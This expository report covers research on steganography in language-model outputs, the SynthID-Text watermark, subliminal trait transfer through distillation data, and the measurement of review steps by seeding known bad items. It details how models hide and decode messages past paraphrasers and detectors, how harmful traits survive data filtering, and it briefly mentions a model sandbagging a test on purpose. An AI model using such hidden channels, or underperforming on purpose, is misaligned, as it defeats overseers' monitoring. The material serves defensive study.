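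If each token in a 500-token answer can carry one hidden bit, the answer can hold 500 bits, or 62 characters at 8 bits each. That is enough for a short sentence or three 128-bit encryption keys. At a tenth of a bit per token, the same answer would hold only six characters.

Many messages need fewer than six characters. An agreed signal that means either "go ahead" or "wait", like the one on the postcard from Lisbon, takes one bit. Capacity also adds up across answers, so a system that wrote 1,000 such answers a day, at one bit per token, could send 62,500 characters daily.

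More advanced models may leave less room for a hidden message. *Shifting-Merging* (2025) reports a trend towards lower entropy in language models. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) explains that larger models tend to predict the next token with less uncertainty, and that training on human feedback can reduce the variety further. A question with one right answer also leaves fewer choices than a request for travel tips.

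### A signal in millions of chatbot answers

Dathathri and colleagues developed SynthID-Text, a watermark that Google adds to text from its Gemini chatbot so that software can later recognise it. A program uses a secret key and the previous four tokens to give every possible next token a score of 0 or 1 for each round of a knockout tournament. It then draws the contestants according to the model's own probabilities. In each match, the token with the higher score for that round wins, and ties are settled at random. The winner of the tournament, which usually had thirty rounds in the experiments, becomes the next token.

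With two competitors in each match, every token keeps its original probability when averaged over the random scores. A detector with the key recalculates the scores, which average about 0.5 in ordinary text and somewhat more in watermarked text. Detection requires enough text but not the model, and the watermark is weaker where the model had few choices.

Google tested the watermark on live users by sending a random share of Gemini's queries to a watermarked version. Across about 20 million watermarked and ordinary responses, the thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller test, raters compared watermarked and ordinary answers to 3,000 questions and found no significant difference in grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. On one open model, the watermark slowed text generation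 by 0.57%.

These tests measured whether people liked the answers. Nobody asked the users to look for a watermark, so the ratings alone cannot show that a suspicious reader would fail to find one. A better reason to expect the reader to fail is that, in the version Google tested, the watermark does not change the probability of any single response, on average over the keys. Someone who collected many responses to one prompt might be more likely to detect the watermark, since it makes the responses slightly less varied.

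SynthID-Text is therefore good evidence that fluent text can carry a machine-readable signal on a large scale. The detector uses an entire response to determine only whether the watermarked model wrote it, so SynthID-Text is not evidence that such text can carry much information.

### What models can do when told to hide a message

The watermark relies on a program that controls each draw. A chatbot given only instructions has to hide a message through its own choice of words, which is much harder. Anwar and colleagues summarise tests from 2025 in which models could reason in simple codes when told to, but did worse as the text became more complex.

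Tailor and colleagues ran a larger test with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all among their makers' smaller models. Each model wrote 2,400 answers to ordinary requests and hid a short message in each, following one of six rules. The same model then tried to recover the message from the text and the rule. Gemini succeeded 89% of the time, Claude 59% and GPT 53%.

These rates measure how often a model recovered the message, not how often the text would have fooled the warden. The message appeared openly in only 14 of the 4,821 texts from which a model recovered it, but some of the others contained a conspicuous string of code characters that a reader would probably question.

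Errors occurred in both reading and writing the hidden messages. In 168 cases, the text contained the message but the recipient missed it. Under one rule that required long answers, GPT-5.4-mini wrote too few sentences in 337 of 400 attempts.

Recipients may also have guessed parts of messages. When the researchers changed one character of the hidden message in 58 texts, Gemini returned the original message 44 times and the changed one 4 times, probably because it corrected what looked like a typing error. But when they replaced the whole message, Gemini returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases, so it was reading the text, not just guessing a likely phrase.

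All these models had a prearranged rule. The evidence on models without one is thin, but part of this experiment comes close to that case. Several rules specified how to turn the message into symbols but not how to work the symbols into sentences. In 706 texts, 675 of them by Gemini, the researchers found the message in patterns the instructions had not mentioned. They had discovered some of these patterns by studying the same texts, which increases the risk of seeing patterns that are not there. As a check, they used the same patterns to search 1,500 texts for unrelated messages and found none.

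For one of the patterns, the researchers gave all three models the same 158 texts, nearly all written by Gemini. Gemini recovered 157 of the messages, GPT 19 and Claude 1. This suggests that two copies of a model may share habits that help one decode the other's messages, even when nobody has told them to. In a mixed set of 72 Gemini texts, Claude's successes rose from 5 to 57 once the researchers explained how to extract the symbols, and GPT's rose from 16 to 30. Claude had failed mostly because it lacked the explanation, while GPT still struggled to extract the symbols after receiving it.

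Training can also produce a private code that nobody designed. Anwar and colleagues describe an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues in which a model summarised loan applications and then made decisions from its own summaries. Training rewarded decisions based on the applicant's nationality. The model first conveyed nationality through a positive or negative tone, which any capable reader could use. After much more training, it switched to a code that gave it an advantage over the original, untrained model. In their own version, Anwar and colleagues saw only the open use of tone.

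### Rewriting the text

One defence is to have a second model paraphrase every answer before anyone receives it. Roger and Greenblatt found that good paraphrasing limited simple hiding schemes to an average of 3 bits per kilobyte of text (about 1,000 characters). The 500-token answer in the example would be about 2 kilobytes of English, so its capacity would fall from 500 bits to about 6, which is still enough to pick one of 64 prearranged messages.

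Anwar and colleagues tested six ways of hiding an applicant's nationality in loan summaries. Two used the formatting, two the wording and two the meaning, such as whether the summary presented the same job favorably or unfavorably. A trained model that read the original summaries made the decision matching the hidden nationality every time. Two paraphrasers then rewrote the summaries. One was told to keep all details and the structure, and the other to disrupt any possible code.

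| Where the fact was hidden | Correct after mild paraphrasing | Correct after aggressive paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting, first scheme | 100% | 61% |
| Formatting, second scheme | 96% | 74% |
| Wording, first scheme | 84% | 38% |
| Wording, second scheme | 50% | 52% |
| Meaning, first scheme | 100% | 95% |
| Meaning, second scheme | 100% | 100% |

A recipient who guessed would be right about 50% of the time, so the mild paraphraser defeated only one scheme. The aggressive paraphraser did much better against formatting and wording, although its 38% result may be less of a success than it looks, because a recipient who noticed the pattern and reversed every answer would have been right 62% of the time.

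Neither paraphraser did much to disrupt the schemes that hid messages in the text's meaning. A faithful paraphrase preserves that meaning, so it also preserves any message that depends on which facts the writer chose or how the writer presented them. A human reviewer can see those choices but has no reason to think they are a signal.

Aggressive rewriting also damaged the summaries. It distorted or lost relevant content in 16% of them, according to an AI judge, compared with 3% for mild rewriting. In one case, it changed annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly expenses of $18,742. When the researchers paraphrased 2,000 summaries that contained no code, a model that read the paraphrases rejected 59% of the applications it should have rejected, down from 67%. A bank that used this defence might stop some hidden messages but also approve more bad loans.

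Anthropic has used paraphrasing to test for encoded reasoning in Claude Opus 4.6. It trained one copy of an earlier version of the model on the original reasoning and another on a paraphrase, then compared their performance. If the copy trained on the paraphrase does worse, the original wording may have contained something useful that the paraphrase lost. But Anwar and colleagues point out that the paraphraser may have removed legitimate reasoning steps rather than a code. Equal performance is just as ambiguous, because there may have been no code, or a code may have survived the paraphrasing.

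### Comparing the text with ordinary text

Detectors for hidden messages learn from labelled examples to distinguish ordinary text from text that contains a message. Yan and colleagues review 60 of these detectors, along with 148 ways of hiding messages. The five detectors that researchers most often use to test new hiding methods date from 2019 and 2020, while detectors built on large language models are recent and little studied. A method that is reported to escape detection may therefore escape only the older detectors.

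Searching for known patterns can also miss hidden messages. Tailor and colleagues used a checking program that already knew each secret message, an advantage no real inspector would have. It found the message in 42.8% of Gemini's texts at first, and in 71.0% of the same texts after the researchers added six more patterns. Gemini, Claude and GPT also recovered 946 messages that the program could not find. These may have been lucky guesses, or the texts may contain patterns that nobody has identified.

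Choosing ordinary text for the comparison is also difficult. An inspector who suspects a person of misusing a known model can generate clean samples from that model. But if the inspector suspects the model itself, its samples may also contain messages. A different, trusted model can supply clean text, but it will have its own style, so a difference between the texts proves little. Anwar and colleagues call the search for clean reasoning circular, because the inspector would first have to know which reasoning contained a code. They recommend statistical comparison as a first screen that requires few resources.

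### Comparing two readers

Anwar and colleagues propose looking at what readers can do with a text. They give it to the suspected recipient and to a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the code. Each attempts a task with the text and without it. If R is the recipient's improvement and T is the trusted model's, then

steganographic gap = (R − T) / R

A gap of 0 means the text helped both equally, and a gap of 1 means it helped only the recipient. Because the method measures effects on behaviour, it could reveal a message even when Cachin's D is zero.

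In one test, researchers trained a model to keep track of coin flips in its notes using four private codewords. Reading those notes improved the model's accuracy by 52 percentage points. A second model, which knew two of the codewords, improved by 37 points, missing 29% of the first model's gain. A model that knew none of them missed 92%. Giving a reader without the full code more time to think reduced this shortfall, because it began to work out the code.

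The researchers also trained a paraphraser to make the notes useful to the trusted reader without changing the recipient's answers. The paraphraser put the hidden information into plain words, which nearly eliminated the gap. They report that their measure also detected all six schemes in the loan summaries, including those that survived paraphrasing.

But the inspector has to choose the right task. The researchers scrambled the words in some written reasoning and left the numbers alone. The gap was almost zero when the task was to solve the maths problem, but large when the task was to tell whether the writer had mentioned being tested. An inspector who tried only the maths task would have concluded that the text hid nothing.

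A positive gap can also mean that the trusted reader is less capable than the recipient. Testing several trusted readers helps to rule this out, and one from the recipient's own model family may be best at decoding the text. In one test, readers based on GPT-4.1 understood more of a retrained GPT-4.1's coded reasoning than readers based on the newer GPT-5 did. A recipient that recognises the test could also hide its advantage by performing badly on purpose.

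The method also requires access to the recipient, and it works only if the message affects the recipient's behaviour during the test. It cannot detect a message meant for an unknown outsider or an instruction to do something next month.

### How much concern is justified now

Anwar and colleagues argue that if these abilities mature, they could "fundamentally undermine existing mechanisms for AI oversight", including reading a model's reasoning for signs of trouble. They point out that undetectable methods already exist, that models can learn codes in training, and that some reasoning already contains language nobody can explain. Tailor and colleagues also worry that steganography could undermine oversight, and add that failing to find a message does not show that there was none.

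The same researchers give most of the reasons not to be alarmed. Anwar and colleagues call current abilities "nascent", and had to simulate encoded reasoning to test their measure. Tailor and colleagues limit their conclusions to models told to hide a message, under the rules and settings they tested. Neither group reports a model that invented a code unprompted and used it to get a message past a competent inspector. The undetectable methods depend on special software that controls the model's sampling, which a chatbot answering a question does not normally have.

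The present evidence supports more caution about text that a model will read. A hidden message needs a recipient that can decode it, and an answer sent to one customer may not have one. When text passes between two copies of the same model, the second copy is a recipient, and Gemini was far better than the other models at reading the patterns in its own texts. Text that developers collect to train another model can pass on traits even if nobody has agreed on a code.

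## Training data that passes inspection and still changes a model

Developers often train one language model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. They call this distillation and use it to build cheaper models or to pass on a skill such as mathematics. Before training, they can filter out malformed or harmful text and have someone read a sample. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a student can acquire a teacher's traits from text that never mentions them, an effect they named subliminal learning. Nature published their work in April 2026.

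### Learning to love owls from lists of numbers

In the best-known experiment, researchers instructed GPT-4.1 to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and filtered out any reference to owls. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure as later researchers use it with open models. In this version, the filter allows only three-digit numbers and separators, leaving 10,000 answers. A second copy of the model, the student, trains on those answers without the instruction about the animal. The researchers then ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

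According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), Cloud's student models named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. The comparison is needed because training on any data can shift a model's answers to open-ended questions, as *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* points out. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning.

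Harmful traits can spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues took number lists from a teacher model that gave harmful answers and removed numbers with negative associations, but the student model still became harmful. Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* takes its title from a student model's advice to someone who had had enough of their husband. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and Fan, 2026) reports 29.55% transfer of malicious responses in a later experiment.

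This is a hidden-code gap, with a shared model serving as the key. It isn't steganography, because nobody has to intend a message; the teacher was only continuing lists of numbers. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) treats deliberate control as a further danger, since a model capable of it could plant a trait in the data or withhold signs of one.

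### Why a shared starting point matters

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, summarise a theorem by Cloud and colleagues about training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). If both started with the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever those outputs are about.

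The reasoning is easiest to follow when training penalises the squared difference between the two models' outputs. Let d be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be a table of how strongly each weight affects each output. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J·d. Training adjusts each of the student's weights according to how much that would reduce the difference, so with a step size η the student's change is

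s = η · Jᵀ(J·d)

The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

s · d = η · ‖J·d‖²

A square cannot be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher whenever their outputs differ at all, even on a question about numbers.

In an invented example, a model has two weights, u and v, both starting at 0. Its preference for owls equals u, and its answer to a number question is u + v. Training one copy, the teacher, to prefer owls moves it to u = 3 and v = 1, so it answers 4 where an untrained copy, the student, answers 0. Training the student toward the teacher's answer raises both of its weights equally, say to 1. The student now has a third of the teacher's preference for owls, although its only training data was the number 4. In a model with a different starting point, the preference for owls might depend on other weights, and the same training would change something else.

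The theorem covers a single tiny step. It doesn't establish whether the trait will become noticeable after thousands of steps or rule out transfer between models with different starting points.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses a simple demonstration by Cloud and colleagues. A small network learns to recognise handwritten digits and also produces extra outputs unrelated to digits. A second network with the same starting weights learns to copy only those extra outputs, using images of random noise. It learns to recognise digits without seeing a digit or a label.

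*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that instructing a language model to love an animal acts much like adding one fixed set of numbers, a steering vector, to the model's internal state. The student learns a similar vector. When the researchers cancelled the vector while the teacher was writing, almost none of the preference transferred. This also helps explain why some traits don't transfer. For four animals, adding the vector directly to the model never made it name the animal, and students did not acquire those preferences either.

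### What inspectors found in the data

Cloud and colleagues looked through the data by hand, asked AI models to classify it, and put examples in a model's prompt to see whether the trait emerged. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, trained a simple statistical classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones. Given one list of each kind, it would rank the panda-loving teacher's list as more suspicious only 53% of the time.

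A single list of numbers may contain no message to find. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often a teacher model began its answers with each number, then replaced all its numbers with random draws at those frequencies. This destroyed any pattern in the order of the numbers, but students of small Pythia models still acquired 40% to 92% of the original effect. Students of OLMo models acquired only 5% to 36%, so order seems to matter more for them.

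Small differences in frequency can show up in a large dataset. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, compared tens of thousands of answers and found, for example, that a slug-loving teacher model slightly overused 8 as a second digit. But even two neutral instructions produced between 8 and 40 such differences until the researchers set a minimum size for a difference to count. An inspector would also need clean data from the same model for comparison, and the extra 8s would not reveal that the teacher loved slugs.

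A link between a number and an animal can sometimes appear without training. *Mechanisms of Subliminal Learning*, a student poster by Boonbandansook, Chooi and colleagues, reports that telling a model to love a particular number raised its preference for a linked animal from 1% to 93%. This is one striking case, and a reviewer would have to know which number to try to find such a link this way.

### Why filtering often fails

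Prasanna and colleagues used 14 teachers with secret habits, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests, and asked the students about those habits. Removing every training example in which an AI grader detected the habit did not significantly change how often students reported having it. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that hidden favourable sentiment could pass between model families. None of the 11 defences they applied to the data reliably stopped it, including an AI judge that had been told what to look for.

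Kim and Choi tried banning the symbols that carried a trait. When they banned an overused character, another replaced it in 102 of 192 combinations of trait and format. After they banned every digit, a teacher model with a preference for snails started writing "snail", and when they banned that word too, it wrote fragments of it.

The widest of their bans still cut the measured transfer to students to a quarter of its original level, while disabling the small part of the teacher that put the trait into its output only halved it. Both methods require control of the teacher while it generates the data, which someone reviewing a finished dataset does not have.

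### How reliably the effect appears

Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced the animal experiment with the open model Qwen2.5-7B and extended it to politicians. A student trained on numbers from a teacher that loved Trump gave his name in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. But students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that loved those animals. The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral.

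The prompt used in a test can hide the effect. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred wolves. During training, Qwen's prompt told it that it was ChatGPT. Qwen mentioned wolves 97.9% of the time when tested with the same prompt, but only 0.9% of the time with its usual one.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect a fragile by-product of LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues trained all the weights of a small Pythia model and still found the effect. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites another experiment in which the effect appeared at every size of LoRA addition once the other training settings suited that size. So switching training methods is not a dependable safeguard.

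### When teacher and student are different models

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect occurs mainly when teacher and student are the same model. Tang and colleagues tested this with models that differed in controlled ways. They counted a student as affected if it was more likely to name the teacher's animal than every control student was.

| What differed between teacher and student | Share of students affected | Median rise among affected students, in percentage points |
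|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Pythia) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Order of the original training data (Pythia) | 47% | 6.0 |
| Starting weights (Pythia) | 16% | 1.9 |
| Starting weights and data order (Pythia) | 19% | 0.8 |
| Architecture (between Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Different ancestry therefore helps a lot, but it doesn't always prevent transfer. One Pythia student gained 61.1 points from a teacher with different starting weights and data order. The models were small, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

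The transfer of more complex traits may depend more on the teacher and student sharing a base model. In the experiment with secret habits, students with the same base model as the teacher admitted to the habit up to 65% of the time on average, while students based on Llama-8B did so 18% of the time. Llama-8B is also much smaller, which may explain part of the difference.

### Changing how the student trains

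Prasanna and colleagues tried to pass mathematical skill from a Qwen teacher to a Llama student without also passing on the teacher's preference for an animal. Ordinary training on 16,000 examples produced a 34% preference for the teacher's animal. Training 16 times on 1,000 of those examples cut this to 2% and kept the gain in mathematics. The researchers don't know why this works or whether it would also prevent misalignment from being passed on.

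Having the student model paraphrase the teacher's answers before training reduced the preference to 5% but also lowered accuracy in mathematics from 77% to 53%. Paraphrasing only the questions left accuracy intact, but the preference was still 22%. Another method is to instruct the student during training to love the animal, so that it doesn't acquire the preference as a default. This worked only when the instruction named the trait precisely, so it is of little use against an unknown trait.

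Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, instead penalised the student for departing from its original behaviour early in training, then gradually relaxed the penalty. This method doesn't require knowing the trait. Across five models that learned from worked mathematics problems, the average rise in the animal preference fell from 3.32 to 0.85 percentage points. The average gain in mathematics fell only from 23.0 to 22.2 points, but Llama's gain fell by 7.3 points.

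Liu and colleagues limited how far the student model could move in the direction of a known trait. This reduced the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of performance on the main task.

### What a data reviewer can do instead of reading

A reviewer can record which model wrote each dataset, that model's base model, any later training, and the instructions it received. As with software, this record is useful only if it goes back far enough. Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the Nature paper, told Live Science that an attacker could train a hidden goal into a model and publish useful data written by it. If someone then trained the same base model on that data, the resulting model could acquire the goal. He thinks accidents are more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies, and the record would help trace accidents too.

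If the teacher and student share a base model, the reviewer can ask for data from a teacher built on an unrelated base model. Where that isn't possible, testing the trained student becomes more important. The tests should compare it, under every system prompt the developer expects to use, with a control student trained on an unmodified teacher's answers to the same questions.

Tests should also cover related traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. Yanagisawa and colleagues found that traits can rise sharply and then fade during training, so a developer who may release an intermediate version has to test that version too.

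These tests can find only traits that somebody thinks to look for. Egan and colleagues offer a way to search for an unknown one. They have the suspect teacher write datasets for several unrelated tasks and train a separate copy of the same base model on each. The skills needed vary from task to task, but the trait should change the weights in much the same way every time. If Δ̄ is the average change in weights and S measures how much the changes vary between datasets, their estimate of the trait's direction is proportional to

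S⁻¹Δ̄

The formula gives most weight to changes that are consistent across the datasets. When the researchers exaggerated the resulting direction, the model began mentioning the teacher's favourite animal in answers on other subjects, so they could identify the trait. They could then remove it with almost no loss of skill. The formula always produces some direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so a person still has to judge whether the exaggerated behaviour is a problem.

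## Measuring whether a review step works

An organisation can find out how much a reviewer of photos, code changes or datasets misses by slipping known bad items into the normal work and counting how many the reviewer approves. The count is useful only if the inserted items test the right weakness.

### What the machine reads and what the reviewer sees

The tester starts by writing down what the machine will process and what will appear on the reviewer's screen. For a code change, this means comparing the bytes in every changed file with the page the reviewer opens. The tester uses any differences between the two to decide what to insert.

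| Artifact | The machine reads | The reviewer sees | Gap to test | Item to insert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passport photo | The pixel values in the file | A small picture | Perception | A retouched morph with a 30% share |
| Code change | Every byte of every changed file | A tidied diff with long files collapsed | Display and attention | A harmless line disguised with direction marks; an obvious flaw in a collapsed file |
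| Training data | Every record | A sample of the records | Attention | Labelled bad records scattered through the whole set |
| Model's answer | Every token | The words on the page | Hidden code | Answers with a message in a code the tester devised |

If the screen hides something, the organisation should repair the display before testing reviewers. Sampling also limits what a reviewer can find. Someone who reads 200 of 10,000 training records will miss about 98% of the bad ones, even if they recognise every bad record they read. A reviewer who finds the tester's hidden messages in model text may still miss messages encoded in a different way.

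### Inserting known bad items

Many airports already run such tests. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and a screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, cite earlier studies in which screeners caught about 80% or 90% of the inserted threats. At the European airport they studied, the average was 88%. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before they return to work if their detection rate falls below a minimum.

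Those rates may overstate how well the screeners detect real threats. Fifty-one people who worked at the airport rated 600 of its test images and judged that 34% looked wrong in some way. For example, a threat might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. Such problems affected 65% of the images with a threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a threat in a bag. Someone who recognises a test image because it looks fake might still miss a real gun. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners. That figure isn't directly comparable with the airport's 12%, but the difference is a reason to distrust any single result.

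Testers elsewhere can reduce this problem by making bad items from real ones. An inserted code change should follow the project's style and come from an ordinary-looking account. Before the test, a colleague who knows about it can try to pick out the inserted items using clues other than the fault. Reviewers should know that tests take place but not when they will happen.

A bad photo or code change inserted as a test could do real harm if the reviewer approves it, unlike a fake threat in an X-ray image, which exists only on the screen. The tester therefore needs a list of every inserted item and an automatic block that keeps these items out of passports, software releases and training runs.

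Inserting test items also changes how people search. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for the letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Adding 50 displays with a known target to 250 ordinary ones helped the students find more of the ordinary targets. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the share of ordinary targets found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. But when every inserted target was of one kind, people became no better at finding the other.

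A seeded test can therefore improve a review while making it look better than it is. The measured miss rate may underestimate how often reviewers miss the kinds of faults that testers never insert, and how often they miss faults during periods when testers insert nothing. Seeding is also not clearly better than adding a second reviewer. In a breast-screening experiment, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

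### How many items to insert

Suppose a reviewer misses a share m of bad items, and each inserted item has the same chance of getting past. The probability that the reviewer catches all n of them is

(1 − m)ⁿ

A reviewer who misses 5% of items has a 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, chance of getting a perfect score on 59 items, and a reviewer who misses more has a smaller chance. Zero misses in about 60 items therefore supports a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence. After a perfect score on n items, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/n, so supporting a rate below 1% takes about 300 items.

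To support a miss rate below 5%, the tester needs 93 items if the reviewer misses one, and 124 if the reviewer misses two. The tester has to choose the number of items in advance, because adding items until the score looks good makes the confidence figure meaningless. Detecting a weak check takes far fewer items. Twelve misses in 60 items suggest a miss rate of 20%, with a plausible range of roughly 11% to 32%.

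The calculation treats the inserted items as a random sample of the bad items that will arrive, but nobody has such a sample of morphs or backdoors. Suppose a reviewer misses 2% of crude morphs and 50% of retouched ones. If all 60 inserted photos are crude morphs, the reviewer could catch every one, but the test would only measure how well they detect crude morphs. If forgers then submit equal numbers of both kinds, 26% of their morphs will get through.

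Dividing the 60 items among six kinds of fault tests the review step more broadly, but it weakens the result for each kind. Catching ten faults out of ten supports only the claim that the miss rate for that kind is below 26%. Dividing the items among reviewers has a similar effect. If 20 reviewers see three items each and catch every fault, that is some evidence about the team's average but almost none about any one reviewer, and individuals can differ widely. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, found that passport officers accepted 14% of fraudulent photos when the person was standing in front of them, but that some officers were very accurate.

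The tester should record the reviewers' false alarm rate alongside their miss rate.

### When bad items are rare

People often miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers looked for targets in pictures that somewhat resembled X-rayed bags. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

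In 2007, Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* reproduced this effect and then largely removed it. Volunteers missed 10% of targets when targets appeared in half the displays, 19% when they appeared in a tenth, and 31% when they appeared in a fiftieth. A second group, who could press a key to correct their previous answer, missed 4%, 10% and 10% at the same three frequencies. So in many of the original misses, people had noticed the target but answered too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff doubt that this explains errors in radiology, where people spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, and they cite a radiology study that found no significant effect of rarity.

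A second chance seems to help less with faces. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, cite an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which volunteers judged whether two photos showed the same person. The volunteers missed 25% of the mismatches when half the pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50% when a tenth were. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, found that security professionals were as prone as other people to miss more mismatches when mismatches were rare. They also cite earlier face experiments in which this effect persisted despite extra time to reconsider, warnings about errors and bursts of frequent mismatches.

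*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people were much more willing to answer that nothing was there, but their sensitivity (d′) did not reliably change. They missed more targets mainly because they raised their threshold for flagging anything. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias, so the average may overstate the effect. The effect may be worse in identity checks, where Weatherford and colleagues found that sensitivity was also lower when fake IDs were rare.

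The effect can be much stronger for extremely rare items. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looking for illegal items found 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

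If a tester inserts too many bad items, reviewers become more alert than they are in normal work. Inserting 60 items at a rate of one per hundred takes about 6,000 reviews. A passport office might manage that in days, but a software team that reviews 200 changes a month would need two and a half years. The team will have to insert flaws more often and treat the resulting miss rate as a best case.

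Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards answering "nothing there" in experiments that gave feedback after every answer, probably because people kept hearing that they had been right to find nothing. It seems better to tell reviewers about the inserted items they missed than to confirm every correct approval. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed targets, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, though they also increased false alarms.

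### Testing a person and a detector together

Suppose a person misses 40% of bad items, close to the rate for the professionals whom Godage and colleagues tested on morphs, and a detector misses 28%. If either can stop an item, a bad one gets through only when both miss it:

share that gets through = P(person misses) × P(detector misses, given that the person missed)

If the person's and the detector's errors are independent, the second factor is 28%, and 11.2% of bad items get through. If the person misses everything the detector misses, the second factor is 70%, and 28% get through, so the person adds nothing to the detector. The tester can find the real figure by sending the same inserted items through both checks and counting how many pass both.

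Some overlap in errors is likely because certain items are hard for everyone. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people searched the same displays twice. In one set of displays, they missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected if errors were independent. Mueller and colleagues cite evidence that people and face-matching systems also tend to make errors on the same pairs of faces.

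The result is very different if the detector only refers suspicious items to a person, who can then clear them. Suppose the detector refers 72 of 100 bad items and the person wrongly clears 40% of those. Together they stop only about 43, fewer than either check would stop alone. Organisations still choose this arrangement because most flags are false when bad items are rare. The procedure that Ngan and Grother recommend for morphs gives the examiner extra evidence, such as earlier photos, so the examiner should do better than someone who only looks at the same picture again. To check this, the tester has to insert a morph at the start of the process and see whether it reaches the end.

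In experiments on ordinary face matching, people who could overrule a highly accurate system usually did worse than the system would have done alone.

| Experiment | People alone | People with the system's advice | System alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* | 75.8% | 85.0% | 97.6% |
| Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* | 65.3% | 78.9% | 92.3% |

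Mueller and colleagues used a system that made no mistakes on the study's photos, and they told volunteers it had been over 99.9% accurate in similar tests. Any volunteer could have scored 100% by copying the system's answers, but none did.

People also accepted bad advice. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, the system was wrong on 6 of 78 pairs, and people's answers on those pairs became less accurate after they saw its verdict. They switched to the wrong answer 33% of the time when their first answer had been a guess, and 6.7% when they had been sure. One human reviewer could mislead another in the same way. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, showed 376 volunteers earlier verdicts on pairs of faces. The verdicts influenced people equally whether they were attributed to a computer or a person.

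An organisation can keep the two judgments more independent by having the reviewer record a decision before seeing anyone else's. In code review, this would mean hiding earlier approvals and the AI reviewer's comments until the second person has finished. Hua and colleagues cite research in which combining independent decisions by people and algorithms gave better results than either alone. The way a result is displayed also affects the reviewer's decision. In experiments by Mueller and colleagues, people who saw only "match" or "mismatch" were more inclined to accept a pair than those who saw a similarity score, and they missed more mismatches.

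The seeded test should include items that the detector gets wrong. The tester can then count how often the reviewer corrects the detector's mistakes and how often the reviewer overrules its correct answers.

### Signs that a check is failing

A long period without flags on real inputs is reassuring only if reviewers are still catching the test items inserted among them. If reviewers catch those but other people keep finding real faults later, the tester is probably inserting the wrong kinds of items.

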